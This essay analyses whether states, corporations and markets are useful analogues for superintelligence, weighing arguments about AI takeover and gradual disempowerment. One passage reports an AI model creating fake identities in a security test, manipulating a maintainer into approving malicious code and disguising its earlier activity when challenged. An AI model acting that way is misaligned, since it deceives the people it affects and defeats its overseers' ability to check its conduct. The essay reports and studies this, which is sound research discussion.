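# States, corporations and markets as analogues for superintelligence, and what they imply about AI takeover

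## Superintelligence, takeover and the three kinds of institution

States, corporations and markets can do things that no single person can, and they often move towards ends that no single person chose. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have therefore compared them with superintelligence, a still hypothetical system that would greatly outperform the best humans in practically all cognitive domains that matter. Can centuries of experience with powerful institutions help us judge whether AI systems could take control from humans, and whether humans could prevent it?

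*Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey page from the research project AI Impacts, asks whether any human organisation has the characteristics that some researchers expect would make a superintelligence catastrophic. If one does, those researchers should presumably expect catastrophe from organisations too; otherwise, they need to say how a superintelligence would differ from organisations.

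### Superintelligence and its forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises all three. A speed superintelligence could do what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that split into parts, and it improves when it gains more intellects or they are better organised. A quality superintelligence could carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do, much as humans do things that other animals cannot.

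Institutions look most like the collective form of superintelligence. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, notes that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone, which is far beyond any single engineer. This advantage shrinks when a task can't be divided among people. The site suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. That claim is untested, but it illustrates what "quality" is supposed to mean.

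The EA Forum entry *Collective superintelligence*, which follows Bostrom's book, requires overall performance that "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Today's firms, governments and scientific communities are themselves current cognitive systems, so none of them can qualify, however capable they are. Bostrom accepts that this makes the threshold relative to the present, and he allows that humanity today might come close to superintelligence by the standard of the Pleistocene. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie 2026) reports an even more demanding usage, in which artificial superintelligence surpasses the sum of human intelligence. No company could meet that standard either, since its staff's intelligence is already part of the sum.

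Whether corporations are already superintelligent depends partly on what they are compared with. A large company looks superhuman at many tasks compared with one person, but it clearly isn't superhuman compared with everything humans can currently do together. The second comparison seems more useful for questions about control, because the people who would have to restrain a dangerous system would be acting together.

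### Takeover, goals and misalignment

An AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over the future and humans cannot take it back. In the sudden version, one system, or many acting together, overpowers humans within days or months, before they can organise a response. In the gradual version, known as gradual disempowerment, companies, ministries and armies hand one job after another to AI because it does the job better or more cheaply. Eventually these institutions no longer need people as workers, soldiers or taxpayers, and people lose the influence that came with being needed. Institutions therefore matter to the gradual version both as something to compare AI with and as the means by which humans would lose control.

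Fears of a sudden takeover usually concern systems that pursue goals. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines goal-directed agency in a way that covers humans, machines and organisations. An agent has beliefs, in the broad sense of states that represent how things are; desires or goals, which represent how it would like things to be; and a capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals in line with its beliefs. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to the kitchen meets all three conditions. A volcano meets none of them in any useful sense, because we can predict what it will do from physics and attributing desires to it adds nothing.

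An agent of this kind may also pursue goals that nobody gave it, because they help it achieve the goals it was given. Having money and staying in operation, for example, help with almost any project. The literature calls these instrumental goals, and Fourie treats a loss of human control as the worst outcome they could lead to, particularly where a system pursues self-improvement or self-preservation. One of Fourie's examples comes from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created several fake identities and tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, the model altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie reasonably calls this anecdotal evidence, since it shows that a model can take such steps in pursuit of a task, but not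 how often models do so or how far they would go.

An agent is misaligned with people when it pursues ends that conflict with their interests, even if it bears them no malice. The same conduct can suit some people and harm others, so a claim that corporations are "aligned" or "misaligned" is clearer when it specifies with whom. For example, a company that saves money by dumping waste in a river may serve its shareholders faithfully while being badly misaligned with everyone downstream.

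### State, corporation and market

The idea of an institution as an artificial being is much older than computers. In the introduction to *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked why we should not say that automata, engines that move by springs and wheels like a watch, have artificial life. He then described the state as "an artificial man", "of greater stature and strength than the natural", that people make to protect themselves. In his comparison, sovereignty is the soul, magistrates and officers are the joints, reward and punishment are the nerves that move each joint to its duty, laws are an artificial reason and will, and civil war is death.

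Hobbes described the state as an artificial man, stronger than the people it protects and made for their safety. He also wrote that man is both its "matter" and its "artificer", meaning that people build the state and are what it consists of. People also build AI systems, but an AI system does not consist of people.

Hobbes was writing about states, and what he says applies less well to corporations and markets. A state gives orders to everyone in its territory and has police and soldiers to enforce them, so residents can't simply decline to deal with it. It has recognised decision-makers, such as a monarch, a cabinet or a parliament, but it has many aims, which change with whoever holds office.

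A corporation normally has no soldiers, but it has legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties. As Fourie describes it, the corporation itself owns property, enters contracts, and sues and is sued in its own name, separately from the people who make it up. It also has legal agency, the further ability to change rights and duties by acting. A newborn child has legal personality but little or no legal agency. A corporation's founding documents traditionally set out a purpose, which makes its aims narrower and easier to state than those of a government. It also has what the philosopher Peter French called an internal decision structure, consisting of an organisational chart and a set of rules about who may decide what. Together, these turn the acts of many employees into a decision of the company.

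A market, by contrast, has no head and no charter, and it cannot sign a contract or appear in court. In the wheat market, for example, buyers and sellers each pursue their own ends, and their trades produce a price that also carries information about what people want and what is scarce. When people say that "the markets" are nervous or want lower interest rates, they mean that many traders are selling, or would buy if rates fell.

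This difference limits what each comparison can support. A market can ruin a town without having any aim, so "misaligned" applies to it only loosely, as a description of its outcomes. A corporation looks much more like the goal-directed AI systems that people worry about. The three kinds of institution also depend on each other. States write the law that makes corporations possible and enforce the contracts that markets rely on, while corporations do much of the buying and selling. Arguments that start with one kind of institution and end with another usually leave out a step.

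### When a collective counts as an agent

List, who developed the theory of group agency with the philosopher Philip Pettit, thinks it is more than a figure of speech to say that a company or a government has goals. His argument starts from social science, where economists model firms as rational actors and theorists of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union the same way during the Cold War. In List's view, a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does. If nobody can make sense of an entity's behaviour without treating it as an agent, there is a provisional case for saying that it really is one.

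The same test rules out most collections of people. The pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, because calling them one explains nothing. Workers on strike coordinate and produce a joint effect, but on List's account they don't form an agent either, because the agency stays with the individual workers. Markets seem to fail the test too. Once an economist has explained what the buyers and sellers did, there is no behaviour left to explain by the market's goals. A group agent, then, is a collective that holds beliefs and aims of its own and acts on them, even if its members disagree bitterly about those aims.

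It might still seem that the views of a group must be the views of its members added up. An example from court procedure shows why they need not be. Suppose that three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. Let P be the claim that a valid contract existed and Q the claim that the defendant broke it. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if both are true, and all three judges accept that rule. In the pattern that List sets out in a paper on this problem, the first judge accepts both claims and each of the others accepts only one:

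| | P: there was a contract | Q: the defendant broke it | P and Q: the defendant is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent, but if the court takes a majority vote on every question, it contradicts itself by holding that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, but that the defendant is not liable. Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma because it can arise for any group that has to form connected judgements, such as a committee or a cabinet.

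To reach a coherent position, the court has to stop taking the majority view on every question. It could vote on P and on Q and let the verdict follow, in which case the defendant is liable although two of the three judges think otherwise. Or it could vote only on the verdict, in which case the defendant is not liable. The judges' opinions are the same either way, so the result depends on the procedure. If there are three necessary conditions and each judge rejects a different one, every condition passes by two votes to one. A court that reasons from the conditions then finds the defendant liable, although every judge thinks otherwise.

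This result depends on the judges voting sincerely. Judge 2 believes that there was a contract and that the defendant kept to it. If he knows that the court will derive its verdict from the separate votes, he can vote "no" on the existence of the contract and get the verdict he wants. Members who care about outcomes can thus bring the group's view closer to their own. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the dilemma empirically and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the dilemma is a lesson about designing majority procedures and doesn't support the existence of group minds.

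The philosopher Manuel Velasquez, as summarised by Fourie, objects on different grounds. He argues that actions always originate in people, and that only people have conscious minds in which intentions literally reside. On his view, a corporation has intentions only in an "as if" sense, by analogy or because a legal system treats it as having them.

A comparison with AI probably needs less than List defends. Whether Velasquez is right matters a good deal for blame. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. We need to know what sort of thing a company is to decide whether this one was itself to blame, but not to decide whether it was dangerous. The comparison with AI can rest on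 a weaker claim, that an organisation can settle on a course which few or none of its members would have chosen, and can follow it steadily enough for outsiders to predict what it will do from its goals. The voting example shows that the first part is possible, but not that it is common.

List goes further and describes group agents as a special case of AI, in which the "hardware" is social instead of electronic. But he notes that a group agent is made up of people and cannot act unless some of them do, whereas people only cause an AI system to exist, and once in operation it may need little or no human input.

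### What an argument from analogy needs

All the arguments from institutions to AI have the same basic form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes. The source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, and therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty. Here the source is the state, the corporation or the market, the target is a superintelligence, and the further feature is whatever the writer thinks has happened between institutions and the people who live with them.

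The strength of an argument from analogy depends more on the kind of similarities it cites than on their number. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that, like the Earth, the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it not unreasonable to suppose that they too have inhabitants. The similarities were real, but they gave little reason to expect life. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds with a chemical structure like that of morphine. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and later tests showed that it did. Schaumann had fewer similarities to go on than Reid, but they were of a kind that could plausibly produce the effect he predicted.

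The philosopher of science Mary Hesse turned this into explicit conditions, two of which matter most for institutions and AI. First, the known similarities should be causally connected, in the source, to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. Second, nothing essential to that causal connection should be known to be missing from the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the causal condition somewhat too strict, since Benjamin Franklin correctly predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning without knowing the mechanism. He relied on a long list of properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. Requiring the shared features to be the ones that produce the outcome is still a good working test.

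Writers have drawn three different inferences from the comparison. The reassuring one is that humanity already lives with agents far more capable than any individual and has kept them more or less under control, so it can expect to do the same with AI. The strength of this inference depends on what has kept those agents under control. If it was law and competition, and these would bind machines as well, the inference has some force. But if it was that corporations and armies consist of people, who can refuse, resign or leak, then control has depended on a feature that AI lacks.

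Another, more alarming inference is that institutions have already slipped out of human control and AI will continue or complete the process. This argument needs evidence that institutions did slip out of control, and that they did so because they were powerful and had goals of their own, two traits an AI system could share. It is weaker if the cause was something peculiar to human organisations, such as the ambition of the people who run them. An analogy can still support alarm more easily than calm, because it is easier to show that a danger deserves investigation than that it is improbable.

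The last inference is that the analogy is irrelevant, because a superintelligence would differ so much from any institution that the history of institutions supports neither of the other conclusions. The same test applies to this inference. An AI system runs on chips rather than people, but that difference defeats the analogy only if being made up of people is part of what made companies controllable or dangerous.

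## Why living with corporations is taken as a reason for calm

People have lived with corporations for a few centuries without being destroyed by them. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, makes the most careful attempt to draw some reassurance from this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She lists gaps in the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or something about as bad. Her final objection is that the argument "proves too much". If it worked for AI, it would also show that corporations are going to ruin the world, which almost nobody believes.

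### The standard case, with "corporation" in place of "AI"

The case Grace argues against has three premises. It concerns "superhuman" AI, meaning AI somewhat more capable than the most capable human. This is a much lower threshold than Bostrom's.

The first premise is that any such system will probably pursue goals. A system with goals is useful because its owner can name an outcome and leave the system to work out how to reach it. Training might also produce goal-directed systems by accident. A system whose goals are somewhat inconsistent has a reason to make them consistent, so it may become more strongly goal-directed over time.

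The second is that these goals will probably be terrible by human standards, and achieving them would be about as bad as leaving the universe empty. Nobody knows how to specify what humans want, and even a slightly wrong goal could put the system in conflict with people, since control over resources helps with almost any goal. Other goals are useful at first but disastrous later. An AI that pursues only a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to increase revenue at everyone else's expense. Even if people agreed on a good goal, training might give the system a different one.

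The last premise is that systems with bad goals would take control of the future. They might do it quickly, through superior technology and scheming, perhaps after rounds of self-improvement, or slowly, by using their greater intelligence to accumulate more money and power than humans can.

Grace then writes the argument out again for corporations:

| | Superhuman AI | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
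| Goals | Any given system will probably pursue goals, since this makes it useful | Any given corporation will probably pursue goals, since this makes it useful |
| Badness | The goals will probably be terrible for humans, since nobody can reliably specify or instil good ones | The goals will probably be terrible for humans, since nobody can reliably specify or instil good ones |
| Control | Systems with bad goals could take the future out of human hands, quickly or slowly | Corporations with bad goals could take the future out of human hands, quickly or slowly |
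| Conclusion | The future will very likely be bad | The future will very likely be bad |

A couple of the supporting reasons, such as those about machine-learning training, don't apply to corporations, but Grace doesn't think they are essential to the argument. The rest of it applies surprisingly well. For instance, the worry about an AI that maximises revenue is recognisably a worry about companies.

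Grace agrees that the problems in the corporate version are real, but says people don't generally regard them as "existentially deadly". She thinks that if her objection is right, the future with AI might look something like the present. Large and powerful systems would seek power and pursue goals that only partly overlap with ours, causing trouble that people and other organisations could mostly contain.

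If the conclusion is false for corporations, at least one of the premises must be false for them too. Someone who still accepts the conclusion for AI has to say that this premise is true of AI and name the feature that makes the difference. The standard case as written doesn't name one, so it is either wrong or incomplete, though its conclusion about AI could still be true.

The objection also doesn't specify which premise fails for corporations, and how reassuring it is depends a lot on which one. If corporations are tolerable because their goals are mostly fine, we would want to know whether an AI's goals will be fine too. If their goals are bad but they have been too weak to impose them, their record is little evidence about how something stronger would behave.

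The objection also has a weak point, its claim that the corporate conclusion is false. Corporations clearly haven't destroyed humanity rapidly. But the standard case allows for a slow loss of control too, with no deadline, and a few centuries of survival can't refute that. Grace relies here on most people not expecting corporations to take control slowly. Someone who thinks they are already taking over will accept both columns of the table.

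### What might separate AI from a corporation

Grace names three features that might explain why corporations don't destroy the world: they are made of humans, who can rein them in somewhat; they are not smart enough; and they are not coherent enough. She doesn't reject any of these explanations, but argues that the case for AI risk then has to mention them. Anyone who invokes one of these features has to show that it is what has kept corporations tolerable and that AI will be different in that respect.

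On the first feature, an AI system isn't made of humans, but it could depend on them in other ways. Grace thinks most of a person's power comes from their place in society, from being employed, paid, trusted and listened to, and people may choose not to give AI systems any of this. The systems might own no property, and the income from their work might go to their owners. So the absence of human employees doesn't settle whether humans could restrain an AI system.

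A large corporation is more capable than the most capable human at a great many tasks. If that is all the standard case means by "superhuman", corporations are superhuman too, which weakens the reply that they are "not smart enough" to take over. A stricter standard would also rule out some AI systems as threats. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. If an organisation of that size isn't smart enough to take over the world, a single AI system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann isn't either, so the danger would have to come from much more capable systems, or from very many of them. Grace accepts that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could take over. Proponents of the standard case need to say where between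 these two extremes AI will end up, and how quickly.

The third feature, coherence, is how far an agent's actions all serve one consistent set of aims. The most coherent agent would be a utility maximiser, which always picks whatever scores best on a fixed measure of outcomes, given its beliefs. It has reason to control anything that affects the score, which is why so many of its possible goals would be deadly. Nothing real is quite like this, because exact maximisation takes more computation than any physical system has. Grace calls real things that push towards goals "pseudo-agents" and places them on a rough spectrum from a thermostat towards the utility maximiser. She thinks humans might not be very far along it, but already seem enough like maximisers to be alarming.

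If corporations are safe because they sit low on that spectrum, will AI systems sit higher? The usual answer is yes, because incoherent systems will notice their inconsistencies and fix them. Grace gives an example in which the fix fails. An agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, so it lowers its opinion of oranges until it likes the two equally. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges, and pears to apples, so its preferences still form a circle. Grace guesses that failed repairs of this kind are rarer than successful ones, but she doesn't know.

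Commercial pressure may not favour maximisers either. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, one of the hosts contrasted an AI told to maximise the number of paperclips with an AI told to act like a very good chief executive of a paperclip company. Grace liked the example but saw how it could still go badly, since part of a chief executive's job is to think about how to maximise paperclips. I take the upshot to be that incoherence might protect us from some AI systems, as it does from companies, for as long as buyers prefer systems that don't maximise.

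Grace thinks that enough of the uncertainties might resolve in dangerous directions to make existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how one would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. She called this a guess, made before she had reviewed other people's arguments. In the interview the following year, she said she had been thinking most about whether it would be good to slow AI down, which suggests that living with corporations had not persuaded her that there was nothing to worry about.

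### Replies to Grace

Jenner and Treutlein's *Response to Katja Grace’s AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022) answered Grace point by point within two months. They think that earlier work already deals with most of the gaps she points to, or that the gaps disappear in a slightly different version of the argument. They argue that people will keep building more capable systems, well beyond AI that is somewhat better than the best human, and that at some point those systems will be able to overpower humanity. Corporations have no clear way to become that powerful, because each contains a small share of humanity, and its members only partly agree on what they want and are hard to coordinate.

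This supplies the missing step, using features that Grace herself had suggested. But the argument then depends on a forecast that AI will outgrow everything humans can do together, even with the AI tools they have by then. Grace had already pointed out that "human level" changes over time. An AI agent making art in late 2022 would have been far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 using AI tools. Jenner and Treutlein also see a danger from corporations, since they think economic incentives could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, though far more slowly than advances in AI could.

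*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that we should expect the largest risks from the most powerful AI systems, and so should compare them with the most powerful organisations rather than with corporations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them many times. Some have seized a great deal of power and brought disaster on many people. No government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever, but the post describes it as plausible, though not probable, that technology and economic change could end both patterns.

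The author also suspects that corporations look harmless partly because governments stop them from doing worse. Some companies might well keep nuclear weapons if the law let them. In a comment below the post, the author imagines us contacting a second Earth where nobody has formed an organisation larger than a family. If its people asked whether larger organisations would be dangerous, the author says, it would be a mistake to tell them only about our experience with corporations.

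I think this reply is hard to answer for anyone who wants to feel calm about powerful organisations in general, though it is less damaging to Grace's narrower point. A nuclear arsenal shows that organisations can put everyone in danger, but it doesn't show that they do so by pursuing alien goals and taking control, which is what the standard case predicts. The author ends up unsure whether the record of governments supports or undermines the case for AI risk.

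Corporations are also building the AI systems that people are worried about. If one of those systems caused a catastrophe, corporations would have caused it, and their record would look very different. So the fact that humanity has survived corporations so far can't count as independent evidence that the next thing they build will be safe.

### Markets and self-improving organisations

Some people go further than Grace and say that we already live with superintelligence, in the form of markets. By "superintelligent" they mean "more intelligent than", and they measure intelligence by the ability to produce goods and services. People who trade produce far more than the same people would with no organisation at all, so on this definition markets are superintelligent. Markets also seem to improve themselves, since world output grows exponentially. They are hard to align, as pollution and monopolies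 show. They are also opaque, since hardly anyone who buys a pencil could say who supplied the wood, graphite and rubber. Humanity has survived centuries of markets, so these four properties together can't be enough to make something an existential risk.

The argument depends mostly on its definition of superintelligence, which sets a low bar by using humans with no organisation as the comparison. Two students who check each other's homework would meet it. The argument therefore shows only that we can survive superintelligence in this weak sense, which was not in dispute.

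The claim about self-improvement has a similar problem. Output can grow because there are more workers or more machines, without anything becoming more intelligent. Exponential growth can also be slow. At 3 per cent a year, output doubles about every 23 years, which gives people a generation to adjust. Grace argues, against people who expect AI to improve itself explosively, that finding a feedback loop does not show how fast it runs. Her point applies equally to people who find the growth of markets comforting.

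Markets also have no goals of their own, so their record can't be a counterexample to a case about goal-directed systems.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, addresses the fear that a machine will repeatedly use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent until it leaves humans far behind. The post argues that many organisations are already more intelligent than humans and already work to become more so, by hiring analysts, buying computers and funding AI research.

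The author had put this to Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, who disagreed. He said that no organisation is better than a typical human at everything humans do, and that organisations run on brains that have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse. The post replies that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, so an oil company doesn't need to be able to compose music. It also counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, so many organisations already include a warehouse's worth of computing hardware.

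Neither reply helps much with the question of takeover. A chess program has every skill relevant to its goal, but it threatens no one, because taking control of a society requires a wide range of skills. If a company's computers count as part of the company, then a company that builds a superintelligence has enhanced its own intelligence. Past enhancements, such as better filing systems and spreadsheets, were milder, but that gives little reason to think this one would be mild.

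The post's conclusion is also somewhat less calm than its title. It concludes that, if the usual premises hold, we should be concerned about organisations whose motives are very unlike those of humans. This is reassuring only if the reader adds that organisations have been improving themselves for a long time without an intelligence explosion. That is true, but an obvious possible explanation is that when a company buys better software, the people who have to think of the next improvement still have the same brains, whereas when an AI system designs a better one, the better system designs the next.

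Commenters on the post offered diminishing returns as another explanation, meaning that each person an organisation adds contributes less than the one before. They disagreed about whether AI would face the same problem. One pointed out that engineers can design computer systems in which the total communication overhead among *n* machines grows roughly as *n* log *n*. The overhead per machine then grows only as log *n*, so going from a thousand machines to a million doubles it. Another answered that many problems in AI get exponentially harder as they get larger, in which case a great deal of extra hardware helps very little. They didn't settle the question. In any case, diminishing returns only slow growth, and as one commenter noted, they didn't stop humanity from getting from hunting and gathering to where it is now.

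### Kuipers and the corporation as an artificial creature

The opening lines of an older paper, *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012), seem to offer the boldest reassurance of all. Kuipers calls the risk that intelligent robots will take over the world "very small" and adds that we already share the world with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations.

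Kuipers, a computer scientist, follows a leading AI textbook in defining an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. The definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, but he shows that corporations do much more. They make plans and use their resources to carry them out. They keep some of their knowledge in databases and memos, and most of it in the minds and skills of their staff. When an employee proposes something, other members check it against the company's goals before the company acts. A large corporation is also distinct from even its most powerful member. Apple, for example, fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

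None of this is an argument that robots are safe, and Kuipers offers little support for that claim beyond his view that hostile robots trying to exterminate humanity are implausible. He is quite worried about corporations, which can exist indefinitely and so can accumulate wealth for far longer than a person can. They use it to influence the voters and laws that are supposed to control them. He compares humanity's prospects to those of chickens and dairy cows, which are in no danger of extinction but aren't free.

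Kuipers doesn't think this is inevitable, partly because corporate goals are less fixed than people assume. He reads American case law as letting directors consider employees, the community or the environment if they can justify it by the long-term value to shareholders, although many people believe the law obliges a company to put profit above everything else. If he is right, the second premise of the standard case is weaker for corporations than it looks, because people inside a company have some freedom to improve its goals.

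But this depends on corporations having people in them. Kuipers thinks that empathy, shame and guilt, along with the law, keep individuals decent. A corporation can't feel these, so he hopes that it might draw on the moral sense of its human members. Elsewhere in the same paper, he imagines that automation could lead to a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or shareholders. Such a corporation would have no human conscience to draw on. It would also be an AI system with money and legal rights, so it is hard to see why Kuipers considers an AI takeover so much less likely than subjugation by corporations.

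## The view that states and corporations are artificial agents already out of human control

Kuipers worried that corporations might come to dominate people. Other writers think this has largely happened. Some of them say that the "singularity", the futurists' term for the moment when machines exceed human understanding and control, took place in the past few centuries. On their view, people already know from daily experience what it is like to live with powerful artificial agents that have the wrong goals.

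### Goals that stop matching human welfare

Tim Maly put the idea briefly in *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 post on his blog, Quiet Babylon. He starts from a scenario in which people press a button whenever a machine answers correctly, and the machine's goal is to get button presses. The machine behaves well while it is weak. Once it is powerful enough, it kills everyone and sets up a faster way of pressing the button, because its goal was close to helping people but not the same.

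Maly wondered whether firms that maximise profit are on the same path. In his account, they long made money by inventing things and selling products that improved people's lives, then became powerful enough to reshape the world to suit themselves instead. His evidence is thin, mostly that the American left and right agree that money has corrupted politics, yet neither seems able to do much about it. He also attached "about a million caveats", because the history of racism and colonialism makes it hard to claim that the pursuit of profit used to be good for people in general. If it never was good for them, the resemblance to the button machine is weaker, since the machine is supposed to turn harmful only after it gains power.

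In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find such stories odd, because the AI can solve problems that no human can, yet never steps back to ask whether its plan is a good idea, as almost every adult has done. He calls this ability "insight", and he came to realise that corporations lack it too. The people in charge of them presumably have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and pushes them to replace their own judgement of what is good with whatever the market decides. For example, when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

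Charles Stross, also a science fiction writer, gave the talk *Dude, you broke the Future!* at a hackers' congress in Leipzig the same month. In it he calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He says each has an overt goal, such as making beer or selling life insurance, and all have a hidden goal of bringing in revenue, because a company without revenue goes bust or a rival takes it over. Companies usually earn revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes they can do better by changing their surroundings so that the money comes in anyway. Car makers spent money on lobbyists to get laws that favoured cars, and towns built around cars are bad for buses and trams. Stross treats the car, oil, road-building and insurance industries as one system, and points out that road accidents, a side effect of that system, kill about one and a quarter million people a year.

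The argument for treating a company as an agent may not extend to a whole system. A car maker has goals, a board and a lobbying budget, but the system of car makers, oil companies and road builders has none of these. It may look purposeful only because its members all gain when people drive more. Stross also credits government regulation with seat belts and crumple zones, so his example shows partial control as well as harm.

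He thinks this kind of control fails in two ways. One is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the body meant to restrain it. Regulators need people who understand the technology, and most of them come from the industry. The other is that rules come too late. The European Union's rule that websites must warn users about cookies would have been useful in the mid-1990s, but it arrived in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people. Uber was eight years old and had spread around the world by the time Europe's top court ruled that it was a taxi service.

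### Runciman on states

The political theorist David Runciman discusses states as well as corporations, and he views these artificial agents much more favourably than the other three writers do. In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) calls the rise of the modern state and corporation "the First Singularity". People built both for their own convenience, and both had powers that no individual had. Over the past two centuries, economic growth accelerated and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman gives states and corporations a good deal of the credit, along with some of the blame for world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage.

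Runciman thinks modern states and corporations are machine-like because people can copy them. Denmark and South Korea have little in common except a blueprint for running a country, which has made both rich and works more or less regardless of who uses it. Rome and the Catholic Church were also powerful, long-lived organisations, but Runciman doesn't count ancient Rome as a robot.

Runciman doesn't think that states are especially intelligent. He draws on Hobbes, who believed that groups tend to be stupider than their members and wanted a state that would function even with a fool in charge. In Runciman's reading, the state is "no smarter than the rest of us" but has "superagency", the ability to act on a scale that no person can. This is a useful correction to the phrase "slow AI", because it means that something can be capable of killing everyone without being clever. The history of states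 is therefore better evidence about what happens when people create something very powerful than about what happens when they create something that can outthink them.

In *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (Lewis and Runciman, 2023), an interview with the journalist Helen Lewis, Runciman lists the four main risks that worry people who study human extinction: AI, climate change, engineered or accidental epidemics, and nuclear war. He says all four are in the hands of states and corporations. If killer robots do kill us, he argues, it will be because we lost control of "the political and economic machines that organize our world". Similarly, he says a president's order to launch nuclear weapons is only dangerous because a large bureaucracy exists to carry it out.

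But Runciman also thinks that people can change these machines. He cites a rough estimate that 100 corporations are responsible, mostly indirectly, for 70 per cent of carbon emissions, and argues that changing those corporations would be easier than changing everyone's habits. When Mark Zuckerberg planned a currency for Facebook, the US Treasury blocked it. Today's technology companies also have no army, unlike the East India Company. "Already out of human control" therefore overstates Runciman's position. He thinks we handed over many of our decisions, benefited from doing so, and can't be sure that we will keep control of what we built.

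He goes further in one sentence of his book, writing that if the world ends, "it won't really be us who did it", but states and corporations. A critic in the New Statesman (2023) complained that his detachment about war, inequality and climate breakdown sounds like political quietism. The sentence is open to that complaint because it makes disasters sound as if nobody in particular had decided on them.

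### Cigarette companies and lung cancer

The American tobacco industry is a good test of this because lawsuits made so many of its internal papers public. In December 1953 the chief executives of all but one of the major cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for the survival of their industry. With the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to keep repeating that there was no proof that smoking causes disease.

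The committee introduced itself in January 1954 with an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in more than 400 newspapers and was meant to reach about 43 million people, according to court papers quoted in *TIRC Announced*. In the text, which PBS reproduces, the committee promised money for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", a research director of "unimpeachable integrity" and a board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette business.

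The committee was less independent than the advertisement suggested. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* reports that Hill & Knowlton ran it from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building. The committee had a budget of $1.2 million in its first year and the support of 23 Hill & Knowlton employees, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). A Hill & Knowlton memo from December 24, 1953 had listed questions that might be worth raising, including why lung cancer had increased most among men when smoking seemed to have grown most among women. This was a fair scientific question, but raising it was also a way for the companies to keep the matter open.

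In 1953 the executives knew that there was serious evidence against cigarettes, though this doesn't mean they knew that cigarettes kill. Later, more damning papers show people in the industry doubting the scientific value of their own research programme, and companies often keeping quiet about results that implicated smoking. The companies also knew that their customers were misinformed about the danger. *Fake News*, a history of disinformation, quotes a document from the records of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson that states the policy openly: "Doubt is our product".

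Identifiable people chose this policy, including Hahn, the president of the American Tobacco Company. According to *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, E. A. Darr, the head of R. J. Reynolds, said in 1953 that a startling claim about health was one of the best ways for a doctor to get publicity. The executives could have warned their customers, or paid for research and left the scientists alone, as their advertisement promised. One major company, Liggett, stayed away from the Plaza meeting, though it was under the same pressure to make money. The start of the campaign therefore looks more like a few powerful men making a decision that suited them than a machine running out of control.

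The decades that followed fit the "slow AI" picture better. The men of 1953 retired and their successors kept up the policy, which is consistent with Stross's comparison of employees to replaceable cells in a body. Any executive who told the truth would have reduced the company's sales and probably his own income. This suggests that replacing the executives would not have been enough to end the campaign while the incentives stayed the same, though it doesn't excuse the people who went along with it.

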